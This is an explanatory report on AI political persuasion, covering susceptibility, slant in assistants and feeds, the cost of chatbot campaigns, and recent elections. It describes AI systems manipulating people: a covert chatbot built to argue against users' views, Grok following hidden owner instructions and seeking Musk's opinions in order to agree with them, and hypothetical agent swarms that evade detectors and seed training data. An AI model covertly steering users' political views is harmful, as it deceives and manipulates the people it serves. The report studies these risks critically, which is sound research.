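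Attitudes to AI may be a better guide than political knowledge to who is easily persuaded. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) notes that earlier experiments found people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it, and Science News reports the same of people who know how AI models work. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) studied 770 people who talked with one of four leading models, and concluded that the models persuaded only certain people, through trust in AI and emotional appeals. "Only" seems too strong, because AI outperformed humans in nearly every subgroup in the much larger experiments, and a sample of 770 could easily miss smaller effects among people who trust AI less.

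The people who trust AI aren't the same group as those who know little about politics. A software engineer who never follows elections may be well protected from manipulation by AI, while a devoted reader of political news who thinks chatbots are neutral may not be.

An honest assistant could do the most good for people who know least. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared how well voters' policy preferences matched the party a language model recommended and the party they had voted for. The predicted improvement from following the recommendation was 43% larger for voters with the lowest level of political interest than for those with the highest, and it was also larger for less educated voters. More interested and better educated voters had less to gain because many already knew which party agreed with them. The study measured what voters could gain by following the advice,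 not whether they would follow it. If they did, the less interested and less educated voters would also have the most to lose from dishonest advice.

### How exposure compares with gullibility

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who agreed to take a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who wouldn't choose to have such conversations might respond differently. Those people probably include the least attentive citizens, who matter most to the argument.

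Hackenburg and colleagues, citing research by Ben Tappin, point out that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are to each person. Audiences may likewise differ more in how often AI reaches them than in how easily it persuades them. AI's lead was about 1.3 times as large among people with low knowledge as among those with high knowledge. Suppose its total effects had the same ratio, so that one conversation moved less informed people by 13 points and better informed people by 10. If 4% of the first group and 16% of the second had such a conversation before an election, average opinion would shift by 0.5 points among the less informed and 1.6 points among the better informed. The less informed would move more only if AI reached them more than about three quarters as often as it reached the better informed. At present, most people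 who get news from chatbots have more than a little interest in news.

The premise that less informed people are easier to steer is therefore plausible only in a weaker form. People who know little about a subject are probably somewhat easier to persuade once they are listening, but the gap looks modest, and education and political attention don't predict well who will believe a false claim. A clearer difference is that the less informed receive fewer competing messages. In Prat's model, people who rely on a single source add the most to its owner's power, even if they are no more credulous than anyone else. Someone who got all their political information from an AI assistant would be in the same position, and good judgement would help them little without a second source to check its answers against.

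## Political slant in the AI assistants and feeds people already use

An assistant or a feed can influence people without anyone running a campaign. When someone asks a chatbot about a ballot measure or scrolls through posts, the company behind the product decides what to say, what to leave out and what to rank first. *Slant* is a consistent political lean in those choices. An assistant that always opens its answer about free buses with the cost to taxpayers has a slant, even if its figures are right and nobody at the company has considered the issue.

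The potential audience is very large. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and Google reported more than 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app in the same month. Google's AI summaries, which appear above search results whether or not people ask for them, had reached 2 billion monthly users by July 2025. These are the companies' own counts, and they include people who don't use the tools for political information. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post from the university's technology policy centre, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. It also cites a finding that 65% of Americans see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

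Users seldom challenge ChatGPT's answers. Al Jadeed's *40 Million Messages: What Do People Ask ChatGPT?* reports on a Rutgers University study of 3.9 million conversations by about 74,000 Americans, who may not be typical users. They disputed an answer in 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for evidence in 0.22%. These figures suggest that a slanted answer would usually go unchallenged, though they don't measure gullibility, since many of the answers were presumably fine.

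### Where slant can enter

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text. Its developers then train it on feedback, rewarding the kinds of answer they want. When someone uses the finished product, the model also receives the supplier's standing instructions, which precede every conversation, and often web search results. Feeds instead influence people by ranking what others have written.

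| Stage | How it could tilt what residents learn about free buses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Most of the articles in the collection favour free buses | The supplier selects the text, but other people wrote it |
| Feedback training | Raters prefer answers that sound sympathetic to passengers | The supplier, through its choice of raters and its rules for them |
| Standing instructions | A hidden line tells the model to stress the tax bill | The supplier, or another company that builds a product on the model |
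| Retrieval | The search finds the transport union's page but not the auditor's report | The supplier, the search engine, and publishers that allow or block access |
| Ranking | Angry posts about the tax appear first | The platform |

One person can edit an assistant's standing instructions in a few minutes and affect every user at once. Retraining the model takes its owner longer and can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended.

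Governments can also pressure AI suppliers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek became known in early 2025 for declining to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings. In July 2025, President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order covers government purchases, but it gives suppliers that want those contracts a reason to consider what the administration would call neutral.

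### Lean that nobody ordered

Most commercial models seem to lean somewhat to the left, though probably not by design. David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), and most of the models' answers came out left of centre. Models that had not yet gone through feedback training scored near the centre, which suggests that the lean comes partly from that training, but their answers were often too incoherent to mean much. Questionnaires are also a poor guide to what a model says in ordinary use, such as when someone asks about bus fares.

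In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to rate the responses of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. An accurate answer can favour one side, so perceived slant doesn't prove error, but it is harder to dismiss when people on the favoured side see it too.

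Training for accuracy may contribute to political slant. Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT found in 2024 that *reward models*, the systems that score answers during feedback training, leaned left after training on datasets meant to teach truthfulness. A company trying to build an honest assistant could therefore end up with a politically slanted one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and the percentage is low partly because most of the answers aren't about politics.

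AI can also reduce political slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning news outlets. The summaries, produced by the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser, were less politically biased than the original articles. Someone who reads a single partisan newspaper might get a fairer account from the summary, but would depend on the company that supplies the browser for that fairness.

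The slant may depend on who is asking. In a Princeton CITP study run from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the American midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races sent the same questions from their own accounts. They sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told which answers had used memory.

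With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. They were at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. The tone towards each candidate and the political lean of the cited websites didn't change, so the difference seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. Among Democrats, for example, the share of answers naming the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48%. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

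These results are preliminary, and the shift among Republicans, taken alone, could be due to chance. If the results hold up, this kind of personalisation moves Democrats and Republicans slightly further apart. That is quite unlike central control, since an elite that wanted to keep power would need to move everyone in the same direction. Personalisation would also make deliberate slant harder to detect, because two people who received different answers could attribute the difference to their own histories.

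### Whether slanted answers change minds

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read accurate summaries of two historical events. These were the Seattle general strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and student protests in 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Participants read either the Wikipedia version or one of three versions by GPT-4o: its default summary, one with a liberal framing, or one with a conservative framing. They then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

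| Summary | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 more conservative |

The default summary's effect would be 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher, but its summaries of similar events still had a liberal framing without that instruction. So a model can move opinion a little even when nobody has asked it to persuade.

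The result for the default summary is the least secure of the three. It was significant for the whole sample but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis found moderate support for no effect within each group. Wikipedia may not be neutral either, so comparing the two sources can't show which is closer to the centre. The liberal version had a clearer effect and moved readers of all three ideologies by similar amounts, while the conservative version moved mainly conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own lean and produced weaker text. If so, an owner who pushes a model against its training will have less influence on readers.

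AI writing assistants can shift the opinions of the people who use them. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant that suggested ways to complete their sentences and had been set up to favour one answer. These people wrote more in favour of that answer, and agreed with it more in a survey afterwards. Two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants, also found that opinions moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it made no difference. The information in the suggestions didn't fully explain the effect, so people may partly persuade themselves when they accept a sentence and treat it as their own.

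Conversations with biased chatbots have produced similar results. In an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025), 299 Democrats and Republicans formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divided a city budget with help from a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Members of both parties moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own. Yujin Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered voters discuss the American presidential candidates with models that had not been told to persuade them. Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, but this before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the models' lean from the effect of thinking about the candidates.

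Researchers assigned all these participants a political task, and the participants answered questions about it soon afterwards. In ordinary use, people ask political questions among many others, and weeks may pass before they vote.

### What happens when someone changes the feed

Researchers can test feeds in ordinary use because many platforms already offer a version without the algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, while the algorithmic feed also adds posts from other accounts and reorders everything. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

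About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined measure of views on current issues (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21). Among them, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalty didn't change.

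Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though about three times as many people were in that part of the experiment. The algorithm had promoted conservative posts and political activists and demoted traditional media. People who started using it began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after it was switched off. Some of its influence therefore lasted through the accounts users had chosen to follow, so a regulator who only ordered a platform to switch off a slanted algorithm might change little.

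This also helps explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, run by academics with Meta, found that political attitudes stayed the same when a chronological feed replaced the algorithmic one. Related experiments removed reshared posts or political advertisements, or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, and also found no effect. All of these experiments took something away from people who had used the platforms for years. They show that a few months without the algorithm doesn't undo its influence, but it may still have shaped people's attitudes before the experiments began.

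The experiment on X cannot show whether the owner wanted the slant. It began several months after Elon Musk bought the company, but Gauthier and colleagues cite research finding that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different management. An algorithm that promotes posts people are likely to react to may favour one side simply because that side's posts get more reactions. The people who switched the algorithm on had also previously chosen to avoid it, so they may respond differently from the majority who never change the default.

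The researchers told PsyPost that an effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small by the usual conventions, but that it appeared in seven weeks and people use these feeds for years. Longer exposure doesn't guarantee a larger effect, though. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 American election. It tested five alternative rankings, most of them designed to make Democrats and Republicans less hostile to each other. Hostility fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, which included a drop of 1.5 points on a 100-degree scale in the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. News knowledge didn't improve.

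The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones. These experiments also change the feed for a few thousand people while everyone else keeps the old one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that a ranking algorithm can also affect what people write, because they learn which posts get attention. An experiment on individual users can't capture how politicians and journalists would adapt if a platform changed its ranking for everybody.

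### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of a slanted assistant. In this field experiment, Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

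After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the standard deviation was 30 points, as in the bus study, the shifts would be about 1 and 11 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The 11-point shift is close to what the large survey experiments found, so the covert chatbot's small effect is unlikely to be due to participants who were unusually hard to persuade.

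The small effect could be due to chance. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for participants' earlier opinions would narrow that range. With or without that adjustment, the experiment makes it very unlikely that two months of this treatment works nearly as well as one open conversation.

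How to interpret that depends on how often the policy came up. If only one person in ten mentioned it and the chatbot moved each of them by the full 0.36, the average over the whole group would be 0.036, almost exactly the observed effect. The chatbot would then be just as persuasive as in a survey experiment, but the policy would rarely come up. Another possibility is that the policy came up for most people, but a few sentences of argument in the middle of other work had little influence on them. Under either explanation, the average is the right figure for a supplier that waits for users to raise a subject. But under the first, a supplier could have a much larger effect by raising the subject itself, at the risk that users would notice or be annoyed.

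Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. That seems right for a single policy over two months. The chatbot also always argued against the user's own view, which made persuasion easier because people who disagree usually move furthest in open conversations. A supplier pushing everyone the same way would waste part of its effort on people who already agreed.

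However, a supplier might slant many topics at once. Suppose someone's vote depends on the sum of their opinions on 30 issues, and an assistant moves each opinion by 0.034 standard deviations towards the same party. If the opinions are unrelated, the sum moves by 0.19 standard deviations, because differences between people partly cancel out across issues, while the nudges all go the same way. If people who side with a party on one issue side with it on all of them, the sum moves by only 0.034. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between any two issues, it moves by 0.07. Slanting everything could therefore matter more than slanting one policy, but only if all 30 issues came up often enough for the assistant to move each opinion by that much.

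The effects might also add up over years of use. A year contains six and a half eight-week periods, so if nothing faded, the total shift would be 0.22 standard deviations. But the effects of one-off conversations fell to about 40% of their original size after a month and about 15% after ten months. If the effects of covert nudges faded at the same rate, a year of them would leave a shift of roughly 0.07 standard deviations. Nobody knows whether repetition slows the fading, as it may if people start repeating the argument to their friends, or whether users eventually notice the pattern and stop listening.

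Omission is harder to rule out because it gives the user nothing to question, unlike the argument Kalla's chatbot had to make. An assistant could, for example, never mention the free-bus trial that went over budget. Shu and colleagues' summaries are closer to omission because they changed only the framing of accurate accounts. They had a detectable effect after a single reading, but nobody followed those readers for eight weeks.

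### When the owner changes the answers

The best-documented cases of an AI company altering its chatbot's political answers involve Grok, which is made by Musk's company xAI and answers questions publicly on X. In February 2025, users who looked at Grok's standing instructions found that they included an order to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

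On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's pay. xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions from then on and to set up round-the-clock monitoring.

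Shu and colleagues note that Grok posted racist and antisemitic material on X in July 2025, after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. xAI apologised and blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo X users' posts, including extremist ones. Days later, people testing the newly released Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk might have said in order to agree with them. If that is right, an assistant can adopt its owner's views even if nobody instructs it to.

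Other changes were made openly. On 10 July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. *The New York Times* put a standard set of political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported that, by 11 July, updates had shifted its answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. Musk could get a particular answer he wanted within a day, but he had much less control over the general direction. xAI has since launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research showing that Grokipedia's political leaning differs from Wikipedia's.

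Users caught the February change quickly because it was written in plain English in instructions they could read, and the May change because it made Grok write about South Africa under a post about baseball. A change in emphasis would not be obvious from any single answer. To find it, somebody would have to ask the same questions repeatedly and compare the answers, as the *Times* and the Princeton researchers did. We know only about the changes that somebody noticed, so we can't tell how many subtler ones there have been, at xAI or anywhere else.

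## Whether AI persuasion reaches enough voters to matter

A campaign that doesn't own an AI assistant or a social media feed first has to get voters to listen. In early 2024 Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio, tried an AI program that telephoned voters. It made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, and nearly everyone hung up within seconds, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*. Most persuasion experiments don't measure this difficulty, because they study people who have already agreed to talk.

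To change a vote, a conversation has to get through several steps:

votes changed = people × P(reached) × P(agrees to talk) × P(stays) × P(changes mind) × P(keeps the change) × P(votes)

Each P is the probability that a person gets through that step, given that they got through the earlier ones. Suppose a campaign for free buses wants to win over 100,000 residents. It texts 60% of them, 2% of those reply, and half of those who reply stay long enough to hear a chatbot's argument, which leaves 600 people. The chatbot changes the minds of 10% of them, 40% of those still agree on polling day, and 60% of those who still agree vote, so the campaign has changed about 14 votes.

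A chatbot that convinced every listener would change only 144. The campaign would do just as well by keeping its current chatbot and raising the reply rate from 2% to 20%. When one of the probabilities is very small, improving the others can't achieve much.

### What it costs to persuade one voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the financial cost of this chain. In its two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots built on early 2025 or older models were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the first experiment, the chatbots and the videos each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points five weeks later. The cost estimates use the five-week effect.

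The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would survive if people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement they couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest estimate, 1%, which reduces a 5-percentage-point effect to 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005. Practitioners told them that 1,000 views cost about $50, or 5 cents each, so persuading one person costs $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

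For chatbots, they paid to recruit people in several ways and assumed that the full 5 points would survive.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific, a survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

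Chatbots look cheaper here because the videos' effect is discounted by 99% and the chatbots' effect isn't discounted at all. If the videos kept 14% of their effect, the experts' median, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If chatbots also kept only 14%, they would cost between about $340 and $530. An equal discount is probably too large for chatbots, because much of the discount for videos reflects people looking away, and someone who is typing replies is paying attention. But Chen and colleagues found that people who came through Meta seemed less willing to engage than the paid participants. The study gives a useful price for a conversation, but it doesn't establish that chatbots persuade more cheaply than advertisements.

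Newer chatbots had a larger initial effect, raising support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 points in the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues. If that effect faded at the same rate as the earlier one, about 7.8 points would remain after five weeks, and the cost per person persuaded would fall to between $31 and $47.

Even a free model would barely lower the price of a conversation, though. Of the $3.68 spent on each chat that began on Meta, $3.63 paid for the advertisement and about 5 cents for running the model. So far, AI has mostly made messages cheaper to produce, and campaigns still have to pay to get voters' attention. The third step of the five-step argument, that AI makes steering cheap, therefore only partly holds so far.

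Attention is also limited. The Meta advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them, or 0.9%, typed at least two messages to the chatbot. If the same share of 130 million American adults did so, there would be 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 people persuaded, scattered across the country. Prolific has only around 110,000 active American users, which would yield 5,500 people persuaded. In both cases, these people would have come to support a tuition policy, and some of them would have voted the same way regardless.

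A supplier whose assistant people already use doesn't have to pay $3.63 to start a conversation. Such suppliers seem to have more trouble changing opinions than reaching people, since users in Kalla's eight-week field experiment were already talking to the chatbot and their opinions still barely changed.

### Three million text messages

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterms used AI to hold text conversations with voters. A human almost always writes and sends the first text, and an AI model takes over if the voter replies. By July, Vector Political, a firm that specialises in this, had sent 2.5 million texts and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) quotes one of the firm's partners as saying that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By the end of October,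 the firm had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), or about 1.2 conversations for every 100 texts. The share of people who talked may be higher, because one person can receive several texts.

Nobody has published how many votes these conversations changed. The illustrative calculation below uses assumptions that mostly favour the campaign: all 35,000 conversations were with different registered voters in one race, all of those voters initially preferred the opponent, and 60% of them voted.

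To estimate the effect on voters, the calculation uses the shifts Lin's team measured of 1.5 and 3.9 points in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland. It treats these figures as the percentage of people who switch sides, which is a rough substitution. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

| Share who switch | Change in margin if a third of the effect lasts | Change in margin if all of it lasts |
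|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 210 votes | 630 votes |
| 3.9% | 546 votes | 1,638 votes |
| 10% | 1,400 votes | 4,200 votes |

The middle column uses the share of the effect that lasted several weeks in those experiments, and the right-hand column would apply if every conversation took place just before voting.

These numbers are big enough to matter in the closest races. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, and a Democrat won California's 13th congressional district by 187 in 2024. But a firm with many clients spreads its conversations across races. If the same conversations were divided equally among 50 races, they would change each margin by 4 to 84 votes, too few to overturn even the California result.

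The true figures are probably lower still. People who exchange ten texts with a candidate's chatbot are more likely than average to support that candidate already, and they probably follow politics more closely than people who delete the message. Campaigns also used many of the conversations to find out what voters cared about rather than to persuade them.

A larger campaign could send more texts, but the reply rate would surely fall. In a state with 5 million registered voters, of whom 3 million vote, changing the margin by one percentage point would require 1.9 million conversations, or nearly two in every five registered voters, if a third of the effect lasts (the middle row of the table). At the same reply rate, that means 33 texts to each of them. Americans received an estimated 50 political texts per phone from *all* senders in all of 2022, according to Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying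 Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024), and many already found that unbearable.

With the most favourable figures in the table, however, 250,000 conversations and about four texts per person would be enough, and a well-funded campaign could manage that. Whether texting could swing a statewide race therefore depends heavily on how persuadable people are about candidates and how late the campaign can reach them. Existing experiments leave both quite uncertain.

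### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Experts had warned of an avalanche of AI-made falsehoods in the 2024 American election. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) found that it never came. Misinformation about mail-in ballots and voting machines was widespread, but most of it used ordinary text posts and images taken out of context. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute studied more than 100 national elections held since 2023 and identified AI interference in 19 of them. They saw no clear sign that results had differed from what polls predicted, Government Technology reports.

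Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 AI-made political advertisements for the 2026 midterms by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. By the last weekend before the vote, there were close to 300, and spending had passed $187 million. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that this was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in 2024. It was still a small part of total advertising spending, which had already reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026).

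Strategists quoted in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the advertisements had not been pivotal, and one suggested that many were too absurd to persuade anyone. More than 90% of the money spent on AI-generated advertisements supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Mike Rogers, Michigan's Republican Senate candidate, released an advertisement that showed his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, plotting inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians in Greek armour, but El-Sayed won. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign showed James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, and Talarico also won.

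The results alone don't show that the advertisements failed. Republicans had a bad year, and those who used AI might have lost by more without it, or by less if voters found the fakes insulting. Paxton had earlier won his primary against John Cornyn, in which an advertisement supporting him showed Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, but its effect is also unknown. The Wesleyan researchers found AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for visible signs of AI, so they could easily have missed a subtle one with no disclaimer. Absurd advertisements may therefore be overrepresented in people's impressions of AI advertising. All the advertisements were also one-way, so they provide little evidence of what persuasive conversations could do.

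Foreign governments appeared to have even less success. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but their efforts seemed minimal. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes several of them. Three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Other operations had some success spreading misleading content, but their organisers seemed to have aims beyond the midterms. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to spread more than 150,000 posts, aimed at Israeli and French voters as well as Americans. An Iran-linked campaign published about 100 articles under invented names, mostly about relations between Iran and the US.

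### How much a quiet election proves

Two uneventful elections are good evidence against very large effects from AI persuasion but poor evidence against small ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an election would look this quiet 95% of the time if AI persuasion had no effect, 80% of the time if it moved the vote by one point, and 10% of the time if it moved the vote by ten. Someone who initially thought no effect and a one-point effect were equally likely should still give the one-point effect a 46% chance after a quiet election. If they were instead comparing no effect with a ten-point effect, the chance they give the ten-point effect should fall from 50% to about 10%.

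A one-point effect is hard to detect because nobody knows what the result would have been without AI. Comparing results with polls doesn't solve this, because polls often miss by more than a point. A poll taken after people have seen the persuasive messages also includes any influence they had, so the result would match the poll whether or not the messages worked. The 2026 midterms were a Democratic landslide, so a one-point shift would have changed few outcomes.

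Some influence may not be publicly known. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that governments or companies might have quietly stopped some operations, that others might become known only much later, and that targets have a reason not to speak up. Private messaging apps are especially hard to monitor. A lack of visible interference might also mean that safeguards worked. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up election units after the US government scaled back its own protection teams in 2025, but outsiders lack the data to tell whether those units made a difference.

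We also can't infer much from the past about a tool that campaigns have only started to use. Convos, another AI texting company, helped ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects AI advertisements in 2028 to be indistinguishable from conventional ones and to target individuals based on what they do online. Better production would address the complaint about absurdity. The targeting is less promising, because personal data has added little to persuasion in experiments.

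These arguments can be pushed too far. If someone treats every quiet election as a sign of well-hidden influence, no quiet election can count as evidence against their view. Forecasters predicted visible disruption in the 2024 elections, and they were wrong.

### Would swarms of AI agents change this?

In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that the forecasts failed for reasons that will continue to apply. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, yet persuasion on that scale has very little effect. The main evidence is a 2017 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which found that 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in general elections had an average effect of zero on whom people voted for. Nine new experiments by the two researchers also averaged zero. In a later study, 1.7 million persuadable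 voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

Simon and Altay explain this partly by the difficulty of reaching people who have endless other things to look at. They also point out that party loyalty often forms early in life and that people give more weight to their own experience than to what strangers tell them. The field experiments included personal contact as well as advertisements, so their results bear on conversations too. AI was nearly twice as persuasive as professional canvassers in text conversations, but an effect twice the size of those in the field experiments would still be close to zero.

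This argument's weakness is that all its field evidence comes from human campaigns. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, accept much of the same history but expect AI to make campaigns more effective. They think the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 shows the limits of relying on people to write, schedule and revise posts. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

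A *swarm*, as they define it, is a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. They expect five advances to help such a swarm:

- One operator could run thousands of personas that coordinate among themselves.
- The agents could map a social network and join the communities most open to their message.
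- Varied language and posting times would defeat detectors that look for accounts behaving alike.
- The swarm could run huge numbers of small tests and spread whichever message worked best.
- It could stay in a community for years at little cost.

The covert experiment on Reddit gives some support to the prediction about detectors, because it ran for months before the public found out. But it was small, and it took place on a forum where people ask strangers to change their minds.

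Swarms might also avoid the step at which most campaign texts fail, because nobody has to agree to talk to them. If a resident reads a neighbourhood forum where thirty apparent neighbours seem to want free buses, the resident may conclude that local people want them, without having heard an argument. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. They also suggest that operators could fill the web with text meant to be used in training language models, so that their claims later reach people through ordinary assistants. The pro-Russian Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few humans visit, seems to have been built for this purpose.

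The two sides disagree mainly about what has limited influence operations. If the limit was the cost of producing and coordinating good content, swarms remove it. But if people's limited attention and distrust of strangers were the obstacle, swarms add more of what was already plentiful, and rival swarms would compete for the same readers. The China-linked accounts of 2026 fit the second view better, since they were active on X before the midterms but attracted few real users. However, those accounts may have been much cruder than the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe, and the paper's predictions depend on how platforms respond. A better test would be whether agents with good memories and distinct personalities attract followers outside their own network. No published experiment has tested this at scale, and it would be hard to run one ethically.

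One of the harms they describe could occur even if the swarm persuaded nobody. If feeds fill up with posts that might come from machines, users and ranking algorithms may rely on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame as signs of trustworthiness. Professional journalists could gain from that, but so could politicians, celebrities and large brands, while ordinary people's posts would reach fewer readers. An established elite would then get a larger share of the public's attention, even if it had nothing to do with the swarm.

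## How past rulers and media owners managed what the less informed knew

Rulers and media owners who already hold the public's attention can skip the steps at which most campaign messages fail. Several managed for years what inattentive citizens knew, without AI, and some left records of what it cost.

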